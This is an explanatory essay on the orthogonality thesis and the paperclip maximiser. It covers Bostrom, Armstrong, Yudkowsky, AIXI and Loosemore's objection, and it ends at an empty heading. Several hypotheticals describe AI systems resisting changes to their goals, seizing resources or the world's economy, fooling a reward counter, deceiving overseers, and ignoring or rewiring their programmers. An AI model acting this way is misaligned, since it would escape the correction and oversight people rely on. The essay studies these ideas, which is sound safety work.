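# The orthogonality thesis: are intelligence and final goals independent, and what do the Gandhi and sociopath examples show?

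## What does the orthogonality thesis claim?

The orthogonality thesis is, roughly, the claim that a mind of almost any intelligence could have almost any ultimate aim. The philosopher Nick Bostrom named the thesis in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). The usual example is the paperclip maximiser, an imagined agent whose only ultimate aim is to maximise the number of paperclips. If the thesis is true, such an agent could be far cleverer than any human and still have no other ultimate aim.

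Many people doubt the thesis because they expect a machine clever enough to outwit humanity to notice that paperclips are not worth much. This is one form of the convergence claim, the rival view that sufficiently intelligent agents would all end up with one of a few sets of goals. In a gloomier form, every AI ends up caring only about its own survival. *Orthogonality Thesis*, an article by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky for the reference site Arbital, contrasts the thesis with both forms. The disagreement matters because if goals come with intelligence, people may not need to give intelligent machines good aims, or may not be able to.

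### What the words mean

Bostrom uses "intelligence" narrowly, for "skill at prediction, planning, and means-ends reasoning in general". A doctor who organises a vaccination campaign well is intelligent in this sense, and so is a swindler who foresees what each victim will believe. In *General Purpose Intelligence*, a defence of the thesis, Stuart Armstrong says he would prefer "efficiency" because "intelligence" has too many connotations, but he keeps "intelligence" because it is the usual term. He judges intelligence by whether an agent achieves its goals across varied situations, regardless of how it works internally.

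In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2014) defines a superintelligence as a mind that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains of interest. An example would be a machine that did better research than any scientist, wrote more successful novels than any novelist and ran companies better than any executive. A chess computer does not qualify because it outperforms people only at chess.

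A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake, and an instrumental goal is something it wants only because it helps to achieve another goal. A commuter runs for a train to get to work, works to earn money, and earns money so that her daughter will be happy. If she wants her daughter's happiness for no further reason, that is her final goal and her other goals are instrumental. The orthogonality thesis concerns only final goals. Intelligence does affect instrumental goals, since a more intelligent commuter might find a better job.

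A utility function is a rule that gives each outcome a number saying how much an agent prefers it. Christian Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, uses the standard account of how an agent with such a function chooses. It estimates how probable each outcome $o$ is under each strategy $s$ open to it, and picks the strategy with the highest expected utility:

$$EU(s)=\sum_{o}P(o\mid s)\,u(o)$$

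Suppose one plan yields 100 paperclips for certain, and another yields either 300 or none on the toss of a fair coin. An agent whose utility is the number of paperclips scores the plans at 100 and 150, so it takes the gamble. If we negate its utility function $u$, so that it wants as few paperclips as possible, the scores become −100 and −150, and it takes the safe plan. Changing $u$ reverses the agent's choice even though its forecasts and arithmetic stay the same.

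Armstrong points out that the thesis is trivially true for agents built on this pattern, because a programmer could swap one utility function for another and leave everything else alone. But many agents, including humans and neural networks, have no separate component that holds the goal. The example illustrates the thesis but doesn't show that it holds for them.

### Bostrom's statement

In the 2012 paper, Bostrom describes intelligence and final goals as "orthogonal axes along which possible agents can freely vary". He writes that "more or less any level of intelligence could in principle be combined with more ..." On a graph of this idea, one axis gives an agent's level of intelligence and the other its final goal. "Orthogonal" means at right angles, so moving along one axis doesn't change the position on the other. (The goal axis is more of a list than a scale, since paperclips, digits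 of pi and human happiness have no natural order.) The thesis is that, with some odd exceptions, every point on the graph corresponds to a logically possible artificial agent. For example, an agent at the highest level of intelligence could have paperclips as its final goal, or human happiness.

Bostrom wrote "intelligence" rather than "rationality" because some philosophers take rationality to include having sensible ends. His example comes from Derek Parfit, who imagined a man who cares about his future pleasures and pains in the ordinary way, except for those that will fall on a Tuesday. The man would rather suffer agony on a future Tuesday than the mildest pain on any other day. Parfit argued that this preference is irrational. Bostrom takes no side, since the man might still be very good at predicting and planning. He could, for example, arrange to have all his surgery on Tuesdays. A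 person can therefore be highly intelligent in Bostrom's sense without being fully rational in the broader sense. For the same reason, Bostrom thinks the thesis could be true even if there are objective moral facts that every fully rational agent would grasp.

He also has a practical reason for the choice, which is that skill at getting things done is what matters when trying to work out what a powerful system would do. Yudkowsky makes the point with Dyson spheres, hypothetical structures that would surround a star and collect its energy. If an agent can build those, defining "intelligent" to exclude paperclip maximisers doesn't change its power or behaviour.

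The orthogonality thesis makes a substantive claim even if intelligence is defined narrowly, as skill at reaching ends, whatever they are. It may be that any mind that could really exist needs some further capacity to plan brilliantly, and that this capacity also shapes what the mind wants. Intelligence and goals would then be different things but would not vary freely. Armstrong foresees the objection that the thesis is trivial, and replies that the opposite view, that any sufficiently intelligent being would behave morally, is surprisingly common. His reply shows that the thesis is worth stating, but not that it is more than a consequence of the definition.

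### The exceptions

The phrase "more or less" allows for exceptions. Bostrom notes that a very unintelligent system might be unable to have very complex motivations, because these would take a lot of memory. They may also take processing power, since an agent may not really have a goal unless the goal affects its decisions. So the corner of the graph with little intelligence and complex goals is probably empty. An intelligent agent with an urgent desire to be stupid is possible, but if it can modify itself, it might not remain intelligent for long.

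Armstrong says more bluntly that the thesis, "taken literally, is false", because some goals refer to the agent's own intelligence. The simplest example is wanting to be much less efficient, and an indirect version is wanting to impress people who want you to be much less efficient. An agent with such a goal would not stay intelligent, and would have had trouble becoming intelligent in the first place. Armstrong's most exotic example uses Kurt Gödel's proof that any consistent formal system rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statement unprovable within it. If a reasoner is treated as such a system, it has an unprovable statement of its own, called its Gödel statement. Armstrong imagines an agent that wants to prove the Gödel statement of the more intelligent being it might become, so the statement it has to prove changes each time it becomes more intelligent.

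Armstrong also excludes goals too complex to use. An agent could accomplish little if its goal took five planets' worth of material to write down, or twenty years to check each time. Yudkowsky also excludes goals that dictate the agent's reasons as well as its results, such as making paperclips for some ultimate reason other than valuing paperclips.

Armstrong allows for impossible goals. An agent could want to disprove a basic law of classical logic, and would soon realise that it had to prove classical logic inconsistent, which mathematicians have occasionally tried to do. Yudkowsky sets aside the goal of making the number of apples on a table both even and odd, since nobody could work towards it even if offered a fortune. They don't really disagree, because Armstrong is asking which goals an agent can have, while Yudkowsky is asking which ones it can pursue effectively.

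None of these exceptions rules out a paperclip maximiser, because its goal is simple and does not refer to intelligence. Armstrong therefore defends a restricted thesis: "High-intelligence agents can exist having more or less any final goals", provided the goals are of feasible complexity and do not refer intrinsically to the agent's intelligence. He limits the thesis to high intelligence because an agent can always be made stupider. He also drops the claim that goals and intelligence can "freely vary" in any dynamical sense. The restricted thesis is about which agents could exist. It leaves open what would happen to a particular agent's goals as it became more intelligent, which is the subject of much of the later argument.

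### Four claims under one name

Even with the exceptions set aside, people use "orthogonality thesis" for four different claims, and good evidence for one can be no evidence for another.

The most modest version of the thesis, which Yudkowsky calls the weak form, is that for any ordinary goal, a highly intelligent agent with that goal could exist. Because this claim concerns "at least one possible agent", a single unsuitable design does not refute it. For example, AIXI-tl, a theoretical model of an agent, can care only about its own sensory data, such as a reward signal. It would be hard to rework it into an agent that cares whether there are enormous diamonds in the world, but some other design might manage that easily.

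Refuting the thesis would require finding a goal that no *capable* mind could have. Arbital's *Orthogonality Thesis*, a longer copy of Yudkowsky's article with notes and readers' comments, mentions an "ultraweak" version, which is all a sceptic has to accept if the only argument is that the space of possible minds is enormous. That space presumably also contains minds that believe 2 + 2 = 5, and those might all be feeble, so its size alone doesn't show that a capable mind could have any given goal.

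A further claim is that people could build such an agent, which does not follow from its being possible. Armstrong grants that his arguments make the thesis likelier, without proving it, when it is restricted to agents humans could make. He sets out to prove the weaker claim that high intelligence puts "extremely little constraint" on final goals. He also expects the first advanced AIs to come from a specific team with specific methods and a narrow target, so for designers the thesis is mainly a warning not to count on intelligence to supply good goals. Arbital adds a useful refinement called implementation dependence, which holds that the methods within human reach are varied enough to produce both AIs with good values and AIs without them. Worries about actual machines depend on a claim like this, because if every feasible method led to kindly machines, it would hardly matter that a paperclip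 maximiser was possible in principle.

Yudkowsky's strong form of the thesis is that an agent with a strange goal needs no special complication. He asks the reader to imagine aliens who credibly offer a fortune for every paperclip. A clever person could work out how to make a great many without any particular intellectual difficulty. On the strong form, an agent that wanted paperclips for their own sake could be at least as good at making them as one doing it for the money. That could be false if, for example, the agent needed a blind spot to keep it from noticing how pointless paperclips are, and the blind spot made it a worse planner in general than the paid agent. Yudkowsky also accepts that it would count against the thesis if an agent found it especially hard to ensure that it kept pursuing an odd goal, or to design successors that shared it.

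Yudkowsky put his confidence at 99%, which the alignment researcher Paul Christiano called "way too high" in the comments on Arbital. They disagreed partly because they had different standards of efficiency in mind. Yudkowsky meant a paperclip maximiser about 95% as cognitively efficient as any agent with the same resources, while Christiano had assumed that the gap must shrink towards nothing as the systems become more sophisticated. Christiano still thought 99% was too high for an agent half as efficient, though he would say "very likely" in that case. His doubts give little support to the convergence claim, because he thinks that if some goals are unworkable for powerful agents, human values are much more likely to be among them than paperclips. He suggests that systems that simply want to reproduce and spread their own influence might have a basic advantage.

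The final claim is that intelligence and goals are uncorrelated in the minds that will actually exist. A superintelligence that wants only paperclips could be possible even if nearly all real superintelligences want something else, just as a millionaire could live in a tent though hardly any do. Armstrong comes close to making this claim when he opens with a list of scientists, from the humanitarian Darwin to the vindictive Newton, and remarks that their ethics do not seem strongly affected by their intelligence. A hand-picked list is weak evidence about correlation, and the restricted thesis does not depend on it.

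Critics often target this last claim. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) describes the orthogonality thesis as the assumption of "an absolute separation" between intelligence and values, and objects that evolved intelligence is value-laden, because what an organism learns depends on what it needs to survive and flourish. If that is right, we have reason to expect evolution, and perhaps processes like it, to produce only certain combinations of intelligence and values, but not yet reason to think that other combinations are impossible.

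Bostrom asserts the possibility claim. The points on his graph represent logically possible agents, and he warns in a footnote that the thesis "does not imply that it would be practically easy" to give a superintelligence some arbitrary goal, or one that respects human beings, even if people knew how to build the intelligence. He does not state the strong form, though his phrase "freely vary" comes close to it. He also does not say that goals and intelligence will be uncorrelated in practice. He suggests ways to predict what a superintelligence will want, which would be useless if real agents had random goals. For example, one could look at what its designers intend or, if it began as a copy of a human mind, at what that human wanted.

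Bostrom adds a separate claim about which goals are easier to build into an AI. In 2012 he thought it "probably technically easier" to build a superintelligence that valued only the digits of pi than one with human-like values. In his 2014 book he dropped the "probably" and called it a lot easier, because a programmer can readily write code to count digits of pi but not to measure human flourishing. He inferred that, without special effort, the first superintelligence might well have a goal like counting digits of pi. This inference depends on how people build AI and does not follow from the thesis alone. The book's opening summary of the thesis is slightly unclear on this point because it calls intelligence and final goals "independent variables", which a reader could easily take as a statistical claim.

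### Human examples

Gandhi would refuse a pill that made him want to kill people, because he does not want people to die and can see that taking it would lead to deaths. The effective sociopath is clever and understands other people well enough to get what he wants from them, but does not care about them.

The Gandhi and sociopath examples come from the debate around the thesis, and neither is in Bostrom's 2012 paper. He instead compares Hannah Arendt, the political philosopher, with Benny Hill, the British television comedian. He writes that their personalities seem vastly different only because people judge by the range of humans they know. An observer who compared their brains side by side might not be able to tell whose was whose. Arendt and Hill are similar relative to the range of all possible minds, and an artificial mind could differ from either of them much more than they differ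 from each other. Bostrom restates the thesis in chapter 7 of his 2014 book, where he uses the same pair and calls them "virtual clones". Neither Gandhi nor a sociopath appears in that chapter, its notes or the book's index.

The Arendt and Hill comparison is a warning against generalising from people to all minds. The other two examples are slightly at odds with that warning because they rely on this kind of generalisation. Even the sociopath, who may be a strange human being, still has a human mind.

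### Instrumental convergence

Bostrom argues that we can predict something about what a superintelligence would do even if its intelligence reveals little about its final goals. His second thesis, instrumental convergence, says that agents with very different final goals would share some instrumental goals, because a few things are useful for almost any purpose. He lists survival, keeping one's present final goals, better thinking, better technology and more resources. An agent whose job is to fetch coffee cannot fetch it if it is dead. A paperclip maximiser that came to want fewer paperclips would probably leave the world with fewer, so its present goal gives it reason to prevent the change. Even modest goals can have this effect. An agent that wanted exactly 32 paperclips might keep acquiring resources forever to recheck its count, as long as checking did not require giving up anything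 it cared about. Together, the two theses lead to the worry that a superintelligence might not value human beings and might have a use for what they need to live. Philosophers disagree about how far the convergence goes. Tarsney reports that Dmitri Gallow and David Thorstad have both challenged the idea that agents would seek power by default. He concludes that the idea contains at least an element of truth but might have limited predictive use, because without knowing an agent's final goals one cannot always say which of its options gives it more power. He thinks the idea is more useful for predicting the behaviour of agents with a good chance of gaining absolute or nearly absolute power.

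## Could a superintelligence want only paperclips?

None of the known exceptions to the orthogonality thesis rules out a paperclip maximiser, but that doesn't show that one could exist. Defenders of the thesis have several positive arguments, most for the claim that such an agent is possible in principle and a few for the claim that people could build one.

### Where the example comes from

Bostrom (2003), in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, used paperclips to warn against expecting human motives in artificial minds. He thought a superintelligence could be content to serve humanity, with no desire to rebel. He also thought it "perfectly possible" for one to have a completely arbitrary goal, such as making as many paperclips as possible, and to resist any attempt to change that goal. He wrote that this might happen if a well-meaning team of programmers made a big mistake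 in designing the goal system. The machine could then turn first the Earth and then more and more of space into paperclip factories.

Tarsney credits the example to this paper. The entry *paperclip maximizer* on the wiki of LessWrong, an online forum that hosted much of this debate, instead credits Yudkowsky with the first mention, on the Extropians mailing list. A message he posted there in March 2003 mentions an AI devoted to making infinitely many paperclips. Bostrom presented his paper that summer but may have written it much earlier, so it is unclear who thought of paperclips first. According to the wiki, the example uses paperclips because nobody is likely to build such a machine and because they stir up none of the feelings that curing cancer or winning wars would.

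Yudkowsky has since said that he meant a different lesson from the one most people took. In Bostrom's story the programmers give the machine the wrong goal, whereas in Yudkowsky's they give it some other goal and its internal processes produce one that looks arbitrary to people. Both stories depend on a paperclip maximiser being possible, but in 2003 Bostrom gave little argument for that beyond pointing out that artificial minds need not resemble ours.

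### One planner, two goals

By 2012 Bostrom had given a reason, which is that an intelligent search for the best plan can serve any goal. For example, a planner on an island with 1,000 inhabitants and one paperclip factory might have three plans to choose from and forecast the results of each.

| Plan | Paperclips made | People alive afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Run the factory as usual | 10,000 | 1,000 |
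| Melt down the cars and boats as well | 500,000 | 900 |
| Strip the whole island, including the water supply | 2,000,000 | 0 |

A planner with the utility function $u(c,p)=c$, where $c$ is the number of paperclips and $p$ the number of survivors, strips the island. With $u(c,p)=p$, it runs the factory as usual. If it valued each survivor as much as 4,000 paperclips, it would choose the middle plan, which scores 4.1 million against 4.01 million for the first and 2 million for the third. Its forecasts are the same in every case, including the forecast that stripping the island will kill everyone.

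A commenter in *Evidence for the orthogonality thesis*, a LessWrong discussion, describes giving the example of a machine like this to people who expect a smart AI to tell right from wrong. They tend to reply that the machine wouldn't be truly intelligent, but they concede that it could still be very dangerous.

The example shows that combining good forecasts with a paperclip goal involves no contradiction. But the planner, like Armstrong's agents with swappable utility functions, is defined to have separate forecasts and goals, and a real mind might not. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* points out that classical decision theory also starts by assuming that what an agent knows is independent of what it values.

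The separation is also easier with three plans than with billions. Our planner is given its forecasts and consults its goal only at the end. A real planner can't examine every plan, so it has to decide which ones to think about and which facts to learn, and its goal will affect those decisions. Christiano, in his comments on Yudkowsky's article, suggests that at some level of organisation a system's behaviour may have to reflect its goals, so that nobody could take a large block of general-purpose thinking and direct it at any goal they liked. Systems with more complex goals would then have to do at least slightly more work. That would limit the thesis, but a goal as simple as paperclips would be among the least affected.

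A more familiar version of the worry is that a paperclip maximiser would be a bad scientist. It would lack the curiosity to study subjects such as electromagnetism, and more inquisitive rivals would overtake it. Yudkowsky replies that anyone who raises this objection has noticed that studying electromagnetism leads to more paperclips. A capable maximiser could notice that too, and would study electromagnetism for that reason. The reply seems right, but it assumes that the maximiser can judge in advance which research will be useful. Human scientists often can't, though an agent with any other practical goal has the same difficulty.

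### The payment argument

Yudkowsky's example of aliens who offer a fortune for every paperclip is meant to show that the goal itself creates no special difficulty for a mind. Anyone who accepted the offer would need to estimate how many paperclips a given course of action would produce, and to find one that would produce a lot. People could make good progress on both tasks while staying sensible. They wouldn't forget to eat, for example, because starving would reduce the number of paperclips they could make.

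Yudkowsky contrasts this with a goal that no payment would help anyone achieve. SHA-512 is a standard procedure that turns any data into a string of 512 bits that looks random. If the aliens paid people to make the SHA-512 output for a complete description of the universe come out as zero as often as possible, nobody would know how to start. Considering whether people could pursue a goal for pay therefore helps distinguish hard goals from those that are merely strange, such as making paperclips.

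The argument then moves from an agent that makes paperclips for money to one that wants them for their own sake. Since the two questions are the same for both agents, the unpaid one should answer them equally well. This step assumes, as Yudkowsky says, that wanting paperclips for their own sake doesn't bring any "defects of reflectivity", meaning weaknesses in the agent's ability to think about itself. A paid worker who wonders why she is making paperclips can remember what she will do with the money. The unpaid agent has no such answer, and might need a blind spot to keep its goal.

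The premise is somewhat plausible. The commuter who wants her daughter to be happy has no further reason for wanting it either, and that doesn't make her stupid. But she doesn't find her goal pointless when she thinks about it, and critics suspect that a paperclip maximiser would. Whether a highly intelligent agent would reject its goal on reflection is a separate question, and the payment argument assumes an answer to it without proving that answer.

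The argument from the size of mind space works equally well for minds that believe 2 + 2 = 5, but the payment argument doesn't. An engineer who really believed that 2 + 2 = 5 would get her sums wrong and her bridges might fall down, but she could want paperclips for their own sake and still do sums as well as before.

Armstrong makes a similar argument about an AI that people might build. Someone with a gun to their head will work hard at almost anything, down to the smallest detail, and the threat doesn't change how clever they are. He proposes a single AI with two parts, one acting as the victim and the other as the gunman. The victim is a human-level AI that values its own survival above everything else. The gunman, which can be quite stupid, measures progress towards some goal, such as the number of paperclips, and punishes or erases the victim if progress is poor. In a gentler version,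 the clever part resembles an employee, and an internal reward replaces wages. Armstrong notes that people have been paid to organise the logistics of genocide and to write long press releases they disagreed with.

Nothing in this machine has to find paperclips worthwhile, so the example needs no premise about reflection. But the clever part wants to avoid punishment, and it might find fooling the counter easier than making paperclips. It is also debatable whether the whole machine wants paperclips when the only part that plans wants to survive. Armstrong uses an informal test under which it could. An agent has a goal if it reaches similar outcomes from very different starting positions, so something that ends up making ice cream whatever the circumstances has ice cream among its goals. He adds that if the clever part were anything like a person, it would soon adopt the goal as its own, as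 some hostages come to side with their captors.

If its premise is true, Yudkowsky's argument shows that a paperclip maximiser is possible and can plan just as well as an agent that makes paperclips for money. It doesn't show how to build a machine that wants paperclips. Armstrong's machine is a rough design for one, but only at the human level and only for a goal that a simple checker can measure.

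### AIXI and other ideal agents

AIXI, which the computer scientist Marcus Hutter devised, is a mathematical description of an ideal agent. At each moment it receives some observations and a number, its reward. It considers every computer program that could be producing what it has observed, and discards those that don't fit. Among the rest it gives more weight to shorter programs, halving the weight for every extra bit of length:

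$$w(q)=2^{-\ell(q)}$$

where $\ell(q)$ is the length of program $q$ in bits. If a program of 100 bits and one of 110 bits fit the evidence equally well, the shorter gets 1,024 times the weight. AIXI then works out what each sequence of actions would lead to under each program, and acts so as to get the highest expected total reward.

Armstrong describes AIXI as the best possible agent of its type, up to a finite constant. It works with whatever reward signal its user supplies. If we connect the signal to a device that counts paperclips, AIXI will pursue a high count as skillfully as it would pursue any other reward. So if an ideal agent of this kind counts as a possible mind, no level of intelligence guarantees humane values.

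AIXI falls short of a paperclip maximiser because it pursues the signal, which can be high when there are few paperclips. One participant in *Evidence for the orthogonality thesis* thought that a machine with a paperclip goal might have a similar problem. It might put a single paperclip in a box of mirrors and declare the number infinite, or rewrite the part of itself that does the counting. Another replied that this depends on how the programmers write the goal. A program that searches for a number satisfying an equation doesn't stop at a number just because printing it would cause someone to change the equation, since that number doesn't solve the equation as it stands. A machine could likewise judge its plans by the paperclips they would produce, and not by what its counter would later show. The first participant allowed that this could work in a narrow program whose programmers had described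 its world by hand, but doubted that it would work in a machine that learned about the world for itself and improved its own design. His doubt is about what people could build. The equation example still shows that wanting paperclips and wanting a high reading are different goals, and that an agent could coherently have either.

The problem affects Armstrong's other ideal agent less. He imagines a supercomputer outside the universe that uses physics to compute the future, like the all-knowing intellect that the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace described in 1814. The supercomputer advises an obedient agent inside the universe. Because it can compute where every piece of wire will end up, it can forecast paperclips directly.

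Neither of these agents could exist. No computer can carry out AIXI's calculation even in principle, and the versions that a computer could run would need enormous computing power. Armstrong tries to extend the argument to real agents with another thought experiment. Suppose that a being like AIXI set out to design an AI that could exist in our world and would pursue the being's goal. It would design the most effective agent that physics allows. That agent could exist whether or not its designer could, because whether a design can be built doesn't depend on who produced it.

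The reasoning shows that there is a best physically possible agent for making paperclips, but not that this agent is very intelligent. If some obstacle prevented efficient minds from having the paperclip goal, the best design would be mediocre, and even a perfect designer couldn't improve on it. Armstrong's conclusion holds if the designer succeeds, which is roughly what a sceptic would deny.

Yudkowsky argues that the sceptic has the harder case to make. Researchers have written down designs for agents that can reason about and modify themselves while keeping whatever goal they are given. As of early 2017, the latest of these needed computing time that grew roughly doubly exponentially with the size of the statements they reasoned about. (The simplest such function, $2^{2^n}$, passes 4 billion when $n$ is 5 and 18 quintillion when $n$ is 6.) Anyone who thinks that all real AIs will value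 sentient life therefore has to claim that these designs can be made efficient when the goal is protecting life but not when the goal is paperclips. No one has given a reason to expect that difference. But Christiano thinks the only robust evidence for the thesis is the behaviour of agents with unlimited computing power, and he notes that this is not evidence about efficiency.

### What a denier must accept

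Armstrong also asks what follows if the thesis is false. There would have to be some goal, G, that no efficient algorithm in the real world could have. A being with unlimited time and intelligence could not design such an algorithm, and neither could a human society that badly wanted to succeed and had a million years, huge resources and a full understanding of AI. Because a society is itself a kind of algorithm, even a rich and highly motivated human society could not achieve G by its own efforts, and nor could any society of aliens. Neither training by reward nor evolution could produce a highly efficient agent with goal G. Armstrong considers all seven of these claims extraordinarily strong, and he thinks the one about a human society's own efforts contradicts everything we know about human nature.

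It does look absurd to claim that a highly motivated society could not make many paperclips. A country that had to make them or face destruction would make a great many. But its citizens would be doing it to survive, which is an ordinary human goal. The case therefore has the same gap as the payment argument, because it shows skill at making paperclips without a final goal of making them. Armstrong also says that the later claims all follow from the first and only illustrate how strong it is. A sceptic who has a reason to accept the first claim can accept the rest with little further difficulty.

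The list is more persuasive about paperclips than about the thesis as a whole. A critic needs only one suitable G to refute the general thesis, and it could be any of endless possible goals, including one nobody has thought of. But the critic can't rule out the paperclip maximiser without showing that all seven claims are true of a goal that is simple, physical and easy to understand.

One can accept all this without thinking that a paperclip maximiser would do well everywhere. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (2020) distinguishes goals and levels of intelligence that are compatible in every environment from those that are compatible in at least one. A maximiser would not last long, for example, in a world whose inhabitants destroyed any machine that wanted paperclips. Armstrong's claim that such agents can exist requires only that their goal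 and intelligence be compatible in at least one environment.

### The oracle argument

Armstrong thinks the thesis is most vulnerable when it concerns superintelligences that people could actually build, because the methods for building them might produce only some goals. His main reply uses an oracle, a superintelligent AI that accurately answers people's questions about the world. Suppose people can build an oracle and also an AI of ordinary human ability that wants paperclips, and they connect the two. The human-level AI asks how many paperclips each of three plans would produce. The oracle answers 10,000, 500,000 and 2 million, and the AI chooses the third plan. The combined system forecasts like a superintelligence and acts to get paperclips, so Armstrong counts it as a superintelligent AI with that goal.

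If the orthogonality thesis is false, then oracles must be impossible. Armstrong finds this very hard to believe, because any superintelligence has to predict the results of its own actions. A critic would have to hold that an agent with the right goals can make these predictions brilliantly but would lose the ability if its goals changed.

A stronger reply for the critic is that a superintelligence might keep its ability to predict but refuse to use it for anyone whose goals it rejects. An oracle that cared about people might refuse to help strip the island, or might lie. Another problem is that a human-level AI can ask only about plans it has thought of, and it may never think of the best ones. It could ask the oracle to suggest the plan that would make the most paperclips, but then the oracle would be searching for ways to make paperclips as well as answering questions of fact, and a sceptic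 may be less willing to grant that people could build such an oracle.

Armstrong suggests some tricks for getting a reluctant superintelligence to make paperclips. A large committee of human-level AIs, all devoted to paperclips, could check everything it did. This would work unless the superintelligence could always deceive them. Another trick uses a kind AI that would do almost anything for one day in exchange for a good enough reward afterwards. Its operators could switch it off that night without giving the reward, and start a fresh copy the next morning. Anyone who denies that this could work has to claim that an algorithm can do a day's work if it will keep running afterwards, but that no algorithm could do the same work if it were going to be switched off. Armstrong admits that such tricks may feel weaker than his other arguments. They also establish something slightly different, since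 the kind AI never wants paperclips.

According to the oracle argument, if people can build a cooperative oracle and a human-level AI with a paperclip goal, they can build something very like a superintelligent paperclip maximiser. Armstrong supports the second condition by pointing to the range of human motives and to ways of extending them. One example, which he calls speculative, would be to take a digital copy of a charity worker who is obsessed with saving lives and replace "saving lives" with "maximising the number of paperclips".

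Armstrong thinks the convergence claim is very unlikely to hold for superintelligences designed by humans. He quotes an online commenter who asked how good a chess computer would have to be before it started feeding the hungry. Another commenter asked in return how good it would have to be before it started killing people or making paperclips, and chess programs are indeed weak evidence about general intelligence. Armstrong's arguments count less strongly against a weaker claim he calls incompleteness, which is that no human-designed superintelligence could have goals from certain large categories. He finds it more plausible that some goals are possible in theory but out of reach in practice.

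### Does imagining one show that it is possible?

Some critics think that all these arguments rely too heavily on imagination. A commenter on Yudkowsky's article compares the thesis to the claim that some whole number must have two different prime factorisations because there are so many whole numbers. None does, even though there are infinitely many. Similarly, the space of minds may be vast and still have a structure that rules out certain combinations of intelligence and goals.

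The commenter's example is an agent with circular preferences, which prefers tea to coffee, coffee to juice and juice to tea. It is easy to describe a brilliant agent like this, but it might pay a little for each swap and end up poorer with the drink it started with. Defenders of the thesis tend to say that circular preferences aren't really goals. The commenter objects that the thesis then depends on what "goals" means. If it means whatever our present understanding of intelligence doesn't exclude, the thesis is probably false, because we may discover further restrictions. If it means whatever goals powerful minds can have, the thesis is true by definition and therefore uninformative.

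Yudkowsky agrees that the size of mind space is only a crude argument, useful for weakening the assumption that an AI will be a strange new kind of person. He denies that his later arguments would support circular preferences, and adds that the conclusions people draw from the thesis still hold if we exclude such preferences. That seems a reasonable answer for paperclips, because an agent with circular preferences runs into trouble as soon as it starts choosing, whereas the island planner chooses without difficulty. AIXI also gives defenders an exact specification with a place for any reward signal. But they lack an equally exact specification of an agent that wants paperclips themselves and could run on a real computer. So the commenter's suggestion that some undiscovered theorem might limit the goals of powerful minds remains open, though nobody has produced the theorem or a reason to think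 it would apply to paperclips.

### Loosemore's incoherence objection

In *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip*, Loosemore (2014) claims to have found the missing contradiction. He mainly criticizes a scenario in which programmers tell a machine to make people happy, and it decides to put everyone on a drip of dopamine, a brain chemical associated with pleasure. People protest that this isn't what they meant, and the machine understands them but goes ahead anyway. Bill Hibbard had earlier made a similar complaint about an AI that fills the galaxy with tiny smiling faces. He asked how it could be clever enough to control the galaxy but too stupid to tell a smiley face from a human one.

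Loosemore goes further than Hibbard. He argues that a superintelligent machine would know its own reasoning was fallible. Its abstract concepts would fit the world only loosely, its probabilities could be wrong, new information could overturn its beliefs, and limited time would force it to cut its searches short. Its designers might also have introduced errors when they updated it. If the programmers tell the machine that the dopamine plan results from such an error and it carries on anyway, Loosemore argues, it must be treating its conclusions as beyond question, even though it knows they could be wrong. He calls treating them this way the Doctrine of Logical Infallibility.

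In a longer version of the essay, *Debunking Fallacies in the Theory of AI Motivation*, he adds that the machine would be unlikely to make this mistake only once. A machine that ignored overwhelming evidence about the dopamine plan would probably have ignored such evidence throughout its development, and so would never have become superintelligent. He even expects such a machine to notice the fault and repair it by asking for a new design, in which many weak constraints settle each decision together so that no single line of code could send it off course. He says that about seven billion minds of this kind already exist, namely human beings, while no mind with general intelligence runs on rigid logic.

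The usual reply is that Loosemore confuses a mistaken belief with an unwelcome goal. According to *Is the Doctrine of Logical Infallibility Taken Seriously?*, a response to him, the AI Yudkowsky has in mind doesn't think itself infallible. It updates its beliefs in response to the protests and correctly concludes that its programmers regard its goal as a mistake. This doesn't change what it does, because nobody programmed it to want what its programmers want.

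A commenter on Loosemore's longer essay supposes that programmers write code to maximise benevolence under one definition, B001, when they really want another, B002. A superintelligent machine would work out that they wanted B002, but the commenter asks why a machine built to maximise B001 would then switch. Another commenter accuses Loosemore of equivocating on "benevolence". If the word is used as the code defines it, the machine is right that the dopamine drip is benevolent. If it has its ordinary meaning, we have no reason to think the machine believes the drip is benevolent, since it may not be aiming at benevolence. Loosemore replies that he meant the ordinary sense all along, that his essay is about the gap between that sense and the code, and that his critics are repeating the view he refuted.

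The critics are right to reject the charge of logical incoherence, because "My makers wanted B002" and "I will maximise B001" don't contradict each other. A woman whose parents raised her to be a violinist can know exactly what they hoped for and still prefer carpentry, without thinking herself infallible. If someone showed her that her joints were badly cut, she would have to change her mind about them, but learning that her parents were disappointed wouldn't show that any of her beliefs are false.

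Loosemore's argument works better for a machine whose goal is to do whatever its makers mean by "happiness". Their protests would then be evidence about what the goal requires, and ignoring them would be a factual mistake. He also proposes "checking code" that compares the machine's plans with its programmers' stated intentions. Yudkowsky had worried that a machine ordered to satisfy its programmers might rewire their brains to make them approve of everything. Loosemore reasonably asks why a machine that has to check before acting wouldn't check before doing that. If these proposals for building a machine with a better goal work, they show that people could avoid the dopamine drip, but they don't show that a machine without such a goal or such code is impossible.

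The objection also barely applies to a machine whose makers really want paperclips, because its code matches their intentions and there is no error to point out. In his replies to comments, Loosemore says that a machine whose designers didn't try to give it empathy falls outside his argument, and he compares it to a bridge that nobody designed to bear a person's weight. He may well be right that building such a machine would be foolish. His argument is more relevant to Bostrom's original story from 2003, in which well-meaning programmers build a paperclip maximiser by mistake. Loosemore gives some reason to think that this mistake is less likely than it sounds, provided that the machine gets its goals and its understanding of the world from the same source.

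Today's leading AI systems are neural networks, which are closer to the design Loosemore favoured than to the rigid logic he attacked, and a little evidence exists on how they respond to the paperclip story. In an experiment described in *SciFi-Benchmark* (2025), researchers told language models to imagine being a superintelligent AI with robot bodies and an order to make as many paperclips as possible. The models could either take over the world's economy or make paperclips with reasonable resources. The researchers tried to push them towards takeover by claiming that humanity would die out if they refused to choose it. Over several attempts the models kept choosing the reasonable option, even without written principles to guide them. The paper takes this as a sign that current models have enough common sense not to misread instructions in the crudest way, and suggests that it may point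 to a problem with the orthogonality thesis.

The results support Loosemore's view that a machine can learn what people mean by an order as well as what the words literally say. But they are weak evidence against the thesis, because a few multiple-choice answers show only what these models chose after people had trained them to be helpful and harmless, and because the island planner would also have understood what the islanders wanted.

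## What does the Gandhi example show?

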